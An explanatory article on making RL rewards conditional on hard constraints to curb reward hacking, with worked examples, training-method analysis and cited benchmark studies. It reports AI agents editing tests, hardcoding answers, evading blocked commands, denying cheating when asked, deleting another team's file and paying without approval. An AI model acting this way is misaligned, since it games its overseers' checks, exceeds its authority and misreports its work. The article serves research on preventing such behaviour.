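# Making an Agent's Reward Conditional on Hard Constraints to Prevent Reward Exploitation

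## What a conditional reward is and which problem it addresses

In reinforcement learning, a conditional reward is a reward that an agent receives only if a stated requirement holds. Designers use it to prevent reward exploitation, also called reward hacking or specification gaming, in which an agent gains a high reward in a way that fails the designers' purpose. Designers often train an agent for several goals by adding up a score for each, which lets the agent offset a low score on one goal with a high score on another. With a conditional reward, an attempt that fails the requirement does not earn the reward that depends on it, however well the agent does on everything else.

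### A coding agent and its tests

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns through trial and error to maximise a numerical reward within an environment (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026, *AI Finds A Way*). Suppose the agent is a language model that repairs software. Its environment is a code repository with a bug and ten automated tests, two of which pass before the agent starts.

The *state* is the situation at a given moment: the files as they stand, the instructions, the output of the commands so far. An *action* is whatever the agent does next, such as editing a file or running the tests. The *policy* is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each state. For a language model that rule sits in the network's weights, and training consists of changing them. After each action the environment returns a *reward*, which is just a number, and the *return* is the total over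 the whole attempt:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A *rollout* is one complete attempt, from opening the repository to submitting the repair. To keep the arithmetic simple, we set $\gamma$ to 1 and give the coding agent a reward only at the end, equal to the fraction of tests that pass. The return then equals the reward, so a rollout that passes seven of ten tests has a return of 0.7. A reward for the final result is called an *outcome reward*.

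Nobody wants passing tests for their own sake, though. The designer wants working code, and the tests stand in for it. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts unit tests in the same class as user ratings, which stand in for helpful conversation. What the designer wants is the *true objective*. What the agent trains on is the *proxy reward*. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write these as $r^*(x,y)$ and $\tilde r(x,y)$ for a task $x$ and an output $y$, and call the difference between them the proxy gap:

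$$\Delta(x,y) = r^*(x,y) - \tilde r(x,y)$$

A gap between the proxy and the intended reward becomes harmful when the proxy ranks a worse output above a better one and training finds that output. If the proxy were exactly 5 points too low on every output, it would still rank all outputs correctly, and training on it would have the same result as training on the intended reward.

A coding agent can easily pass every test without fixing the bug. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) presents programming problems in which an agent can hardcode the test cases (write a function that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers) or edit the test files. According to NIST, the US standards agency, developers began to encounter reward hacking as they turned to reinforcement learning for tasks like software development. Choosing a better proxy has limited benefit, because *Defining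 and Characterizing Reward Gaming* proves that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them is constant.

### The boat that didn't finish

The standard illustration, which predates coding agents, comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress along the course, and OpenAI assumed that this score would reflect the aim of finishing.

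The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just after they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. It scored on average 20% higher than human players.

The agent had learned very well, though its behavior can look like a failure to learn. DeepMind (2020) explains the target points as a *shaping reward*, which is given along the way to make a distant goal easier to learn. Shaping can change which policy is best unless it has a "potential-based" form, in which, roughly, returning to the starting point cancels whatever the agent earned on the trip. The boat's points didn't cancel, so circling was the better policy for the reward as written.

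On a scale where the average human score is 100, the circling agent averages 120. If OpenAI had awarded the target points only to a boat that crossed the finish line, endless circling would have earned 0 and an ordinary race would still have earned 100, so the agent would have had to finish to earn any points.

Requiring the boat to finish is an improvement, but it doesn't yet produce the race OpenAI wanted. The condition doesn't address speed, and the boat still gets points for circling in the lagoon. The best policy is now to circle for as long as the rules allow and then finish. To prevent this, the designer would also have to cap the target points or make the reward fall with finishing time. A boat that crosses the line in flames would also get the full reward. The condition rules out strategies that fail it, but doesn't change the reward for any others.

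### Three ways to write the requirement into the reward

Suppose the designer also requires the coding agent to leave the test files alone. Let $R$ be the fraction of tests that pass, and let the *cost* $C$ be the number of test files the agent edits. The designer can combine $R$ and $C$ in three basic ways.

A **weighted sum** scores the requirement separately and adds that score to the reward, giving $w_1 R + w_2 Q$, where $Q$ is 1 if the agent left the test files alone and 0 otherwise.

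A **penalty** subtracts a price for each violation: $R - \lambda C$.

A **gate** multiplies the reward $R$ by an indicator that is 1 if the condition $C = 0$ holds and 0 if it doesn't, which gives $R \times \mathbf{1}[C = 0]$.

Suppose an agent attempts the same task in three rollouts. In the first, it makes an honest but partial repair and passes seven tests. In the second, it edits a test file and passes all ten. In the third, it does nothing and passes the two tests that were already passing. The weights below are 0.8 for the tests and 0.2 for the requirement, and the penalty is shown at two sizes.

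| Rollout | $R$ | $C$ | Weighted sum | Penalty, λ = 0.25 | Penalty, λ = 0.5 | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest partial repair | 0.7 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Edited a test file | 1.0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Did nothing | 0.2 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The weighted sum and the lower penalty both rank the cheating rollout highest. They agree because, with a single possible violation, $0.8R + 0.2Q$ equals $0.8(R - 0.25C)$ plus a constant. Choosing the weights therefore sets the size of the penalty, even though the designer never states it.

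Doubling the penalty gives the honest repair the highest reward. The break-even penalty is 0.3, the difference in reward between passing ten tests and passing seven. On a harder task, where an honest attempt passes only four tests, it rises to 0.6. A penalty that deters cheating on easy tasks can therefore fail on hard ones, where an agent gains the most by cheating.

A large enough penalty separates violating rollouts from compliant ones as cleanly as a gate does. Since $R$ is never above 1, any $\lambda$ greater than 1 pushes every violating rollout below zero and so below every compliant one. The penalty still differs from the gate in two ways. First, it ranks a rollout that edited one file above a rollout that edited five, whereas the gate gives both zero, so the agent gains nothing by violating less. Second, the designer must keep $\lambda$ above the maximum reward, even when the reward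 changes. If the designer adds a bonus of up to 0.5 for short code, a $\lambda$ of 1.1 no longer covers the most an agent can gain. The gate needs no such adjustment, provided that the gate also applies to the bonus.

A gate that multiplies a violating rollout's reward by zero can fail if rewards can be negative. For example, if the designer also deducts points for slow work, a compliant rollout might end at −0.1, which is lower than the violating rollout's zero. To prevent this, the designer has to keep the reward behind the gate at zero or higher, or explicitly set the reward for a violation below the lowest reward a compliant rollout can get.

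Penalties are still common, often for good reason. The usual objective for training on human preferences, which Wang and colleagues write out, is the score from a learned reward model minus $\beta$ times a measure of how far the policy has moved from a reference model. Training is meant to move the policy somewhat, so a penalty makes sense there, but making the reward conditional on no movement would not. Other methods adjust the penalty weight $\lambda$ during training to keep violations within a set limit.

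### What the training step does with these numbers

Rewards matter only through the updates they cause. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training method that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, has the model attempt the same task several times and scores each rollout against the others. The *advantage* of rollout $i$ is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

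$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training then makes a rollout's actions more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. In the basic version, every action in a rollout shares the same advantage, so when a cheating rollout has a negative advantage, any useful edit in it becomes less likely along with the cheat.

Treat the three rollouts above as one group. Under the gate the rewards are 0.7, 0 and 0.2. Their average is 0.3 and their standard deviation about 0.29, so the honest repair gets (0.7 − 0.3) / 0.29, or about +1.36. The same calculation fills in the rest:

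| Rollout | Penalty, λ = 0.25 | Penalty, λ = 0.5 | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest partial repair | +0.60 | +1.14 | +1.36 |
| Edited a test file | +0.81 | +0.16 | −1.02 |
| Did nothing | −1.41 | −1.30 | −0.34 |

In the middle column, where the penalty is 0.5, the honest repair ranks first, as the designer intended. But editing the test file still has a *positive* advantage, because the idle rollout pulled the group average below the reward for that edit, so this update makes cheating more likely. The penalty would have to exceed 0.55 to make that advantage negative in this group, well above the 0.3 that was enough to get the ranking right. The threshold would change with a different mix of rollouts.

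The gate avoids this here, but it also depends on differences in reward between rollouts in the same group. If the task had given reward only for passing all ten tests, the honest repair, the cheat and the idle rollout would all have received 0. Every advantage would then be zero, and the policy would not learn anything from the task, including to leave test files alone.

### What waits for what

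So far the gate has made the task reward wait for good conduct. The agent collects for passing tests only if it kept its hands off the test files:

$$R_{\text{task}} \times \mathbf{1}[\text{conduct acceptable}]$$

A gate can also run in the opposite direction, with task success unlocking other rewards. Designers often add *auxiliary rewards* for how the agent does the work, such as a tidy format, brevity or sensible use of tools. These are usually easier to earn than the task reward. Say the designer offers 1 point for a working repair and up to 0.3 for brevity. In a plain sum an agent that submits an empty repair collects the full 0.3, since nothing is shorter than nothing. If the bonus waits for success, the empty repair earns zero:

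$$R_{\text{task}} + \mathbf{1}[\text{task succeeded}] \times R_{\text{aux}}$$

The finish-first rule for the boat is a gate of this kind, since finishing was the task and the target points were the extras.

The two directions prevent different exploits, and people who talk about "gating the reward" don't always specify which one they mean. Making the brevity bonus conditional on success doesn't stop an agent from faking success by editing the tests and collecting both the task reward and the bonus. If the task reward is instead conditional on good conduct, the empty repair still earns its 0.3, because an agent that does nothing has broken no rule. A designer who wants to prevent both exploits can nest the conditions by making all reward depend on acceptable conduct and the extras depend on success as well.

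### Two things "hard" can mean

In this subject, a hard constraint is a requirement whose violation no amount of success elsewhere can offset. A gate is hard in this sense, but it doesn't make violations physically impossible, as a hard limit in ordinary engineering does. An agent under a gate can still edit the test file, but it receives no reward if it does. A read-only file system is hard in the engineering sense because any attempt to write to the file fails.

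A gate withholds the reward when the agent violates a constraint, so the agent learns from violations that have already happened. This is acceptable for a test file in a throwaway copy of a repository, but poorly suited to a production database, where a single violation can do lasting harm. Training with a gate also makes a violation less likely without bringing its probability to zero.

A gate is also only as reliable as its *checker*, the program, sensor or judging model that decides whether the condition holds. Suppose the checker catches edited test files 20% of the time. Cheating then earns 0.8 on average, while the honest repair earns 0.7. With enough false passes (violations that the checker accepts), the gate acts as a small penalty that the gains from cheating can outweigh.

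Physical blocks are absolute, but only on the route they cover. Rogero recounts that when Alibaba's Qwen developers blocked certain GitHub actions to stop agents from looking up solutions, the agents tried to get around the block with other commands.

A gate on the training reward stops operating when training ends, and after that it affects the agent only through whatever tendency it left in the policy. A block, by contrast, keeps working for as long as someone keeps it in place.

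### How often current models exploit their tasks

Several groups have measured that tendency in finished models. The most recent results come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated while completing ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

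Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives more of the cheating rates in the table. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both had a rate of 4.1%, four open-weight models ranged from 16.6% to 44.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 had 50.9%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8%. Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. One agent, assigned to free space in a shared cache, deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using.

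The differences between neighbouring models deserve little weight. For example, the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, which nearly reaches the rate for Gemini 4 Neon. The difference between 1% and 60% is large enough to take seriously. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Because the tracker compares finished models that differ in far more than their training rewards, we can't tell from it whether gating produced the best models' results.

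Other tests give quite different numbers. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the same tests, reports cheating attempts in anywhere from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475). *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found a similar range of 0% to 13.9% across 13 models on multi-step tasks with tools.

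*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study by the security company Dreadnode, also measured cheating, using 22 models and 23 hacking challenges. When the models were not instructed against cheating, 37.1% of all passes involved it. The models passed 41.5% of the challenges but solved only 26.1% honestly. An earlier NIST audit of logs from the same family of challenges had found cheating in 0.3% of the logs. Rates vary across these studies partly because each group counts different things. Cheating as a share of passes will usually be higher than as a share of runs when most runs fail. The rates also depend on the tasks and on how closely anyone read the logs, so a model's rate of reward exploitation is specific to the test used to measure it.

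What an agent believes it will be rewarded for also matters. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models in teams. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted (the coding agent's ungated reward, stated in words), 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Of the agents that then saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.

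It is unclear whether the problem shrinks as models improve, and the three results Rogero compares conflict. The software company Cursor found that more capable models generally exploit their tasks more, with OpenAI's GPT models as the exception. *ImpossibleBench* found the same pattern, but with Claude as the exception. *SpecBench*, which tests coding agents on long tasks, found less exploitation among more capable models.

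## Choosing which reward should wait for which requirement

The designer has to decide how to combine the separate rewards long before anyone can measure how often the finished model cheats. The simplest choice is to add them.

Take an agent that answers questions by searching a document collection. The designer pays 1 for a correct answer and 0.2 for each of four good habits: citing a source, searching sparingly, not repeating a query and keeping to a set format. The questions are hard and the habits are easy. An agent that shows every habit but never answers correctly earns 0.8. An agent that has none of the habits but answers correctly 30% of the time earns only 0.3 on average. Paying for the habits only when the answer is correct reverses that order:

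| Strategy | Plain sum | Habits pay only if the answer is correct |
|---|---|---|
| All four habits, never correct | 0.80 | 0 |
| No habits, correct 30% of the time | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| All four habits, correct 30% of the time | 1.10 | 0.54 |

The bottom row earns the most under both rules, so if the habits don't reduce the agent's accuracy, the plain sum also eventually leads the agent to that behavior. The plain sum fails when the habits and accuracy conflict, for example because a sparing search misses the evidence, or because the agent learns the habits first and then has little reward left to gain.

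### How much accuracy the agent can trade away

Suppose the habits do reduce accuracy. Under the plain sum, an agent that adopts all four and answers correctly with probability $p$ earns $p + 0.8$. This is more than the 0.3 it earned without the habits, even if it never answers correctly.

Under the gate, the same agent earns $1.8p$, which is more than 0.3 as long as $p$ stays above about 17%. So the bonuses can still make up for lost correct answers. The agent can gain reward even if it gives up almost half of its correct answers, provided that it shows good habits on the rest. In general, if the bonuses add up to $B$ and a correct answer is worth 1, the agent can lose a share of up to $B/(1+B)$ of its correct answers without a net loss of reward. That share is 44% for $B = 0.8$ and 9% for $B = 0.1$.

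Small bonuses are therefore a good idea with or without a gate, but the gate changes how much accuracy an agent can lose in pursuing them. Under the plain sum, a total bonus of 0.1 can offset a loss of 10 percentage points of accuracy. That is a modest loss for an agent that is right 90% of the time, but an agent that is right 8% of the time could lose all of its accuracy. The gate limits the loss to the same share of the agent's accuracy on easy and hard questions, so the designer doesn't need to know in advance how hard each question is.

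Lowering a weight can also have no effect on part of the training data. Suppose GRPO compares four wrong answers to the same question, two with the habits and two without. Under the plain sum, their rewards are $B$, $B$, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both $B/2$, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1 whatever the value of $B$. A smaller bonus therefore doesn't weaken the update, and on every question the agent can't yet answer, it trains on habits alone. With the gate, all four rewards are 0 and the group has no effect.

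### Lowering the weight on brevity, then making it conditional

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) at the chipmaker NVIDIA tested both remedies on DeepSeek-R1-7B, a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, which they trained on competition mathematics. The model received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and another 1 for a response of at most 4,000 tokens (word fragments). The length requirement is much easier to meet. A smaller model trained on these rewards reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 training steps, while its correctness dropped.

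They then kept the correctness weight at 1 and lowered the length weight. At 0.75 and 0.5, the share of over-length responses on AIME, a hard American school competition, moved by at most 1.3 percentage points. It rose clearly only when the length weight was 0.25.

This may be because, with a length weight of $w$, a long response is worth writing only if the extra working raises the chance of a correct answer by more than $w$. At a weight of 0.5, the increase has to be more than 50 percentage points, which is hard to achieve, while at 0.25 it has to be more than 25.

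Instead of shrinking the length reward further, the designer can make it conditional. Liu and colleagues give a general rule for a reward $r_k$ that waits for a reward $r_l$ to reach a threshold $t$. With the indicator used earlier for gates, it is:

$$r_k' = r_k \times \mathbf{1}[r_l \ge t]$$

In the mathematics runs, this meant that a short response earned the length reward only if its answer was correct. With both rewards at full weight, a long response now earns more on average if it is more than twice as likely to be correct as a short one. Suppose the model solves a hard problem 20% of the time with a short response and 45% of the time with a long one. The short response earns 0.40 on average and the long one 0.45, so the model should write the long one. On an easy problem, with chances of 90% and 95%, the model should write the short response, because it earns 1.80 on average instead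 of 0.95 and is only slightly less likely to be correct.

The results fit that pattern. The table shows them for GDPO, the training method Liu and colleagues propose, with the untrained model for comparison.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, untrained | Accuracy, plain length reward | Accuracy, conditional | Over-length, plain | Over-length, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 55.4% | 53.1% | 57.7% | 0.2% | 12.3% |
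| AMC | 82.9% | 84.0% | 85.9% | 0.3% | 3.8% |
| Olympiad | 58.2% | 59.7% | 60.8% | 0.4% | 6.2% |
| MATH | 93.6% | 93.9% | 93.9% | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Minerva | 49.8% | 53.8% | 53.4% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

Training with the plain length reward made the model worse at AIME. With the condition added, training made it better, but about one in eight AIME responses exceeded the length limit. The untrained model exceeded the limit on 85.6% of them, so most of the reduction in length remained. The condition changed almost nothing on MATH, where the model was already right more than 90% of the time.

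The accuracy gain deserves some caution because the 2024 AIME has only 30 problems, so 4.6 points is fewer than two of them. The condition also helped less under GRPO. AIME accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, but over-length responses rose from 2.1% to 29.2%, and accuracy fell by about a point on each of MATH, AMC and Olympiad. Adherence to the length limit weakened in every comparison, while the accuracy gain depended on the training method and was large only on the smallest test.

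The condition also made the weight useful again. When the model earned the brevity reward only for correct answers, lowering that reward's weight from 1 to 0.25 steadily raised the share of over-length responses on both AIME and MATH. A designer can then use the condition to set which goal comes first and the weight to set how strongly to reward brevity.

In a later experiment on programming problems, Liu and colleagues gated one extra reward and left another ungated. The model earned the length reward only if its code passed every test, but it earned the other reward whenever its code ran without errors, even if it passed no tests. Adding this ungated reward under GDPO cut the share of buggy programs on all four test sets, from 13.2% to 2.5% on one of them. Test pass rates fell by 0.2 to 3.3 percentage points. Code has to run before it can pass a test, so this reward mostly encourages the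 same behavior as the main one. However, an empty program also runs without errors, and the lower pass rates are a small sign that the two rewards competed, which a gate would have prevented.

### The search agent that improved its score and got worse

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes what happened when a plain sum had five parts. The agent was a language model with 4 billion parameters that answered factual questions by searching a fixed copy of Wikipedia. When Verma rewarded only correctness, it often answered from memory and ignored the search tool. Verma therefore added rewards and penalties for how it searched:

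$$R = F_1 + w_g\,\text{grounding} - w_c\,\text{cost} - w_r\,\text{redundancy} - w_a\,\text{action errors}$$

$F_1$ measures how much the words in the agent's answer overlap with those in the reference answer, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. Grounding measures how much of the answer appears in the passages the agent retrieved. The three penalties apply to the number of tool calls, near-duplicate queries and malformed calls.

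At step 500, the training score was rising and the agent exactly matched the reference answer on about 26.8% of questions kept out of training. By step 1,000, the training score had reached about 0.50, but exact matches had fallen to about 19.9%. The run collapsed at step 1,302, with responses growing until the length limit cut them off. Verma doubled the limit, and the run collapsed again at step 1,416.

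Verma says the agent learned to look busy and well sourced without being right. The log for step 1,000, with about one query per question and grounding at about 88%, suggests slightly different behavior. An agent that searches once and copies an answer from the results avoids nearly all of the three penalties and collects the grounding reward. It looks sparing and well sourced, but it is often wrong. The general criticism of the sum still applies, because every term except $F_1$ has the same value whether the answer is right or wrong.

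### A gate that opens gradually

Verma's repair keeps all five terms but multiplies the four behavioural ones by a gate that depends on $F_1$:

$$R = F_1 + g(F_1)\,A, \qquad g(F_1) = F_1 \cdot \sigma(F_1), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Here $A$ is the grounding reward minus the three penalties, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The gate takes these values:

| $F_1$ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
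|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $g(F_1)$ | 0 | 0.052 | 0.172 | 0.311 | 0.468 | 0.731 |

A completely wrong answer receives no grounding reward, and a perfect one receives 73% of the nominal amount. The gate is nearly linear between these points because the sigmoid only rises from 0.5 to 0.73. Multiplying by $F_1$ alone would have nearly the same effect.

The gate is also less strict than "pays only when correct" suggests, since an answer with an $F_1$ of 0.5 still receives about 43% of the bonus for a perfect answer.

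Verma argues that a smooth gate is better than an all-or-nothing one because it keeps the reward differentiable and the updates stable. That reason doesn't hold for GRPO and similar methods, which treat the reward as a plain number and never differentiate it. Verma also argues, correctly, that a smooth gate distinguishes a nearly correct, well-sourced answer from a nearly correct guess, so the agent still gets a signal when few of its answers are perfect. But even a smooth gate stays shut if $F_1$ is close to zero on almost every rollout.

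How strong is the evidence that the gate was what helped? Verma compared the full design with four altered versions:

| Change to the reward or training | Result |
|---|---|
| $F_1$ alone, no behavioural terms | Collapsed, with excessive searching; Verma stopped it at about step 600 |
| Plain sum, no gate | Survived, but did worse and declined |
| Gate fixed at a constant value | Worst of the four |
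| Gate kept, a separate stabilising method removed | Survived, but with erratic progress |

A gate fixed at a constant makes the reward a plain sum with different weights, so its poor result agrees with the NVIDIA finding that weights are an unreliable way to set priorities. But the ungated run in this comparison survived, whereas the original ungated run collapsed, so Verma credits the gate with better learning and not with preventing collapse. A longer limit didn't fix the original run, which rules out one cause of the collapse, but causes other than the shape of the reward are still possible.

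The measurements are also noisy. Early in the project, Verma's team scored checkpoints (saved versions of the model) on about 36 questions per dataset, which gives a margin of error of about 16 percentage points on each dataset. Averaging over six such datasets would still leave a margin of about 8 points on the difference between two checkpoints, slightly more than the fall from 26.8% to 19.9%. Even with 500 questions per dataset, two evaluations of the best gated agent gave 30.8% and 23.1%. Verma calculates that reliably showing a 5-point gain takes about 16 training runs of each design, and concedes that most of the project's small gains lacked that support.

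The search agent is best read as a clear illustration of a failure that the arithmetic predicts, but it is weak evidence of how much a gate helps. The NVIDIA runs are better evidence because they changed one term of the reward and were evaluated on five benchmarks.

### Penalties that vanish when the answer is wrong

Verma's formula has a flaw because it puts rewards and penalties behind the same gate. When $F_1$ is 0, neither applies, so a wrong answer after one search earns as much as a wrong answer after forty.

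The gate weakens the search penalty more than it may seem when the agent is usually wrong. If the agent answers 28% of questions perfectly and gets the rest completely wrong, the gate multiplies the penalty by 0.731 on those 28% and by 0 on the others. The average penalty for an extra search is then about a fifth of its stated value. On a question the agent always gets wrong, it effectively trains on $F_1$ alone, and Verma found that an agent trained on $F_1$ alone searched excessively.

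Large penalties cause a stranger problem. Suppose, using invented weights, that a well-sourced answer adds 0.2 to the reward and each search subtracts 0.05. The table compares Verma's arrangement with one that still requires passing the gate to earn the grounding reward but applies the search penalty whether or not the agent passes.

| Rollout | Penalty inside the gate | Penalty outside the gate |
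|---|---|---|
| Wrong, 1 search | 0 | −0.05 |
| Wrong, 40 searches | 0 | −2.00 |
| Correct and sourced, 4 searches | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Correct and sourced, 40 searches | −0.32 | −0.85 |

When the penalty is inside the gate, an agent that has searched forty times gets more reward for a wrong answer than a correct one, because a wrong answer removes the penalty. This happens whenever the behavioural terms add up to less than about −1.37. Verma's agent was limited to four turns per question, which probably kept the total well above that threshold. An agent allowed hundreds of steps has no such protection. None of Verma's four comparisons moved the penalties outside the gate, so the flaw's practical effect is unknown.

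Moving the penalty outside can discourage the agent from searching at all. Suppose four searches give the agent a 10% chance of a correct, sourced answer. The expected reward before the penalty is about 0.11, but the penalty for the searches is 0.20, so the agent does better by not searching. A designer can avoid this by penalizing only the searches beyond the first few and capping the total penalty. If the first four searches carry no penalty, the expected reward for trying is about 0.11, compared with 0 for giving up.

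### Whether to put every reward on the same scale

NVIDIA's GDPO and GRPO differ in the order of two steps. GRPO adds the rewards together and then compares the totals within the group. GDPO compares each reward within the group separately, then adds the results and rescales them across the whole training batch. Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with two rollouts and two rewards worth 1 each. If one rollout earns nothing and the other earns a total of 1, GRPO gives the better rollout an advantage of 0.71. If the better rollout earns both rewards, GRPO still gives it 0.71, but GDPO gives it 1.41. (They use the sample standard deviation, hence 0.71 where the formula used earlier would give 1.)

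Verma tried a similar idea on the search agent, with the opposite result. Verma's method, Group-Decomposed Policy Optimization, also compares each reward separately within the group before combining the rewards. It is different from NVIDIA's method, though both are abbreviated GDPO. Verma ran four versions, and none did better than the gated sum.

Verma blames the equal scaling. After each reward has been compared separately, small differences in redundancy count as much as large differences in correctness. With five equally weighted rewards, correctness gets only a fifth of the total weight. The rewards also conflict, because an agent that searches thoroughly tends to find better evidence but incur higher costs.

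The two results conflict less than they appear to. NVIDIA's mathematics runs had only two rewards, correctness and length, and in the best of those runs the length reward was already conditional on correctness. NVIDIA's method also includes the final rescaling across the batch, and some runs without that step failed to converge. Verma's four failures are not all clean tests, because one version crashed or became unstable and another, which included gating, ran out of memory at about step 213.

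Comparing rewards separately seems to preserve detail without establishing which one matters most. If one reward has priority, the designer still has to build that in, and making the other rewards conditional on it does this more reliably than scaling them all equally.

### Two benchmarks that multiply instead of adding

Some tasks call for a much simpler gate. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, present a benchmark of 69 long software projects, 18 of which ask a coding agent to make existing code faster. The reward for each step of those projects is

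$$r = c \cdot v$$

where $c$ is 1 if the code's outputs pass the correctness check and $v$ is 1 if the speed-up beats that of a reference solution. Either one can be 0, and then so is the reward. A sum would be useless here, because code that skips the calculation and returns nonsense is extremely fast. The correctness check also covers functions that the agent sped up in earlier steps, so it can't gain speed in one place by breaking another.

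The product of $c$ and $v$ is reliable only if both are measured well. While testing the benchmark's defences, Zeng and colleagues found that a cache could return stored outputs for repeated inputs. The outputs were correct, and the measured speed-up on one encryption function was 194-fold, against 38-fold for the reference solution. Both conditions held, though the encryption code was no faster. They fixed this by changing the inputs slightly on every timed call. Because the flaw was in how they measured speed, no way of combining $c$ and $v$ would have removed it.

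Rupawalla (2026), in *Bank-World*, combines a gate with a weighted sum. This benchmark has 50 simulated banking tasks, half of them completed from a single request and half in conversation with a simulated manager. For the single-request tasks, the reward is

$$r = G\,\frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $v_i$ is 1 if the attempt meets criterion $i$, $w_i$ is that criterion's weight, and $G$ is 1 only if the attempt meets every mandatory criterion. In the conversational tasks, the weighted score makes up half of what is behind the gate, and the share of automatic checks passed makes up the other half.

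The program that computes the single-request scores contains no $G$. It subtracts 1 for every failed mandatory criterion and then raises any negative result to 0. These come to the same thing. The weighted score $S$ is never above 1, so after $k$ failures the result is

$$\max(0,\; S - k) = \begin{cases} S & \text{if } k = 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } k \ge 1 \end{cases}$$

The floor turns this large penalty into a gate, because it gives one failure and five failures the same score. The penalty is equivalent to a gate only if $S$ stays at or below 1. If someone later added a bonus of 0.5 for speed, an attempt that failed only one mandatory criterion, with a weight of 0.17, could still score 0.83 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.33. Writing the gate explicitly avoids this problem.

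A model can earn a high reward while failing a criterion that isn't mandatory. In each single-request task, Rupawalla makes two criteria mandatory, the main decision and the required actions. A criterion for proper conduct isn't mandatory and has a weight of only 0.03 to 0.07. In an equipment-financing task, seven of eight attempts by Google's Gemini 4 Argon failed the conduct criterion because they overwrote a review note and lost a fact recorded in it. The model's average reward on that task was still 0.939.

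Rupawalla audited nine of the conversational tasks and found 41 attempts in which the agent paid without approval or paid an amount other than the approved one. All of them scored zero. In one, Gemini transferred $51,800 when it had approval for $43,650, and the manager approved the larger sum about three minutes later. The transfer turned out to be correct, but the agent had no authority to make it at the time. Five attempts by OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol also scored zero for paying $20.47 less than the approved amount, because the gate treats a small mismatch the same as a payment with no approval.

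Neither benchmark's formula was used to train a model, so they show how to write a gate but not what an agent learns from one. The Bank-World scores suggest that a strict gate leaves little information in the score. Of 1,600 attempts, 812 scored zero, 658 scored full marks, and only 130 scored in between.

Rupawalla also checked what an agent would score by doing nothing. In 45 of the 50 tasks, the mandatory requirements force such an agent's reward to zero. In the other five, it could in principle score between 0.67 and 0.90 if the judging model accepted every criterion it assesses. To rule this out, each task needs at least one mandatory requirement that the agent can meet only by doing work.

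### Deciding what to gate, weight and penalise

For each thing the designer wants, the deciding question is what it is worth when something else goes wrong.

| What is true of it | Where it goes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An attempt that violates it is unacceptable, however good the result | Gate the whole reward on it | Getting approval before paying |
| It has no value unless the task succeeds | Gate its own reward on success | Brevity |
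| It does harm or wastes resources whether or not the task succeeds | Penalise it outside the success gate, up to a limit | Excess searches |
| It is a step towards success that the agent still has to learn | Give it a small ungated reward | Code that runs |
| The designer would accept less of it in exchange for something else | Give it a weight | Speed against memory use |

The order of the rows matters. Harm that no result could justify belongs in the top row, and only lesser harm should carry a penalty that a good enough result can outweigh. The ungated reward in the fourth row needs a check to ensure that it isn't given for a trivial attempt, such as an empty program.

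For the coding agent, these choices might give

$$R = \begin{cases} R_{\text{task}} + \mathbf{1}[\text{task succeeded}]\,B - P & \text{if it left the test files alone} \\ -0.1 & \text{if it edited them} \end{cases}$$

where a working repair earns 1, the brevity bonus $B$ is at most 0.1, and the penalty $P$ for wasted commands is at most 0.05. A short, efficient repair earns 1.1 and a long, wasteful one earns 0.95. A failed attempt earns between −0.05 and 0. Editing the tests earns −0.1, because a reward of 0 would beat an honest failure that wasted a few commands.

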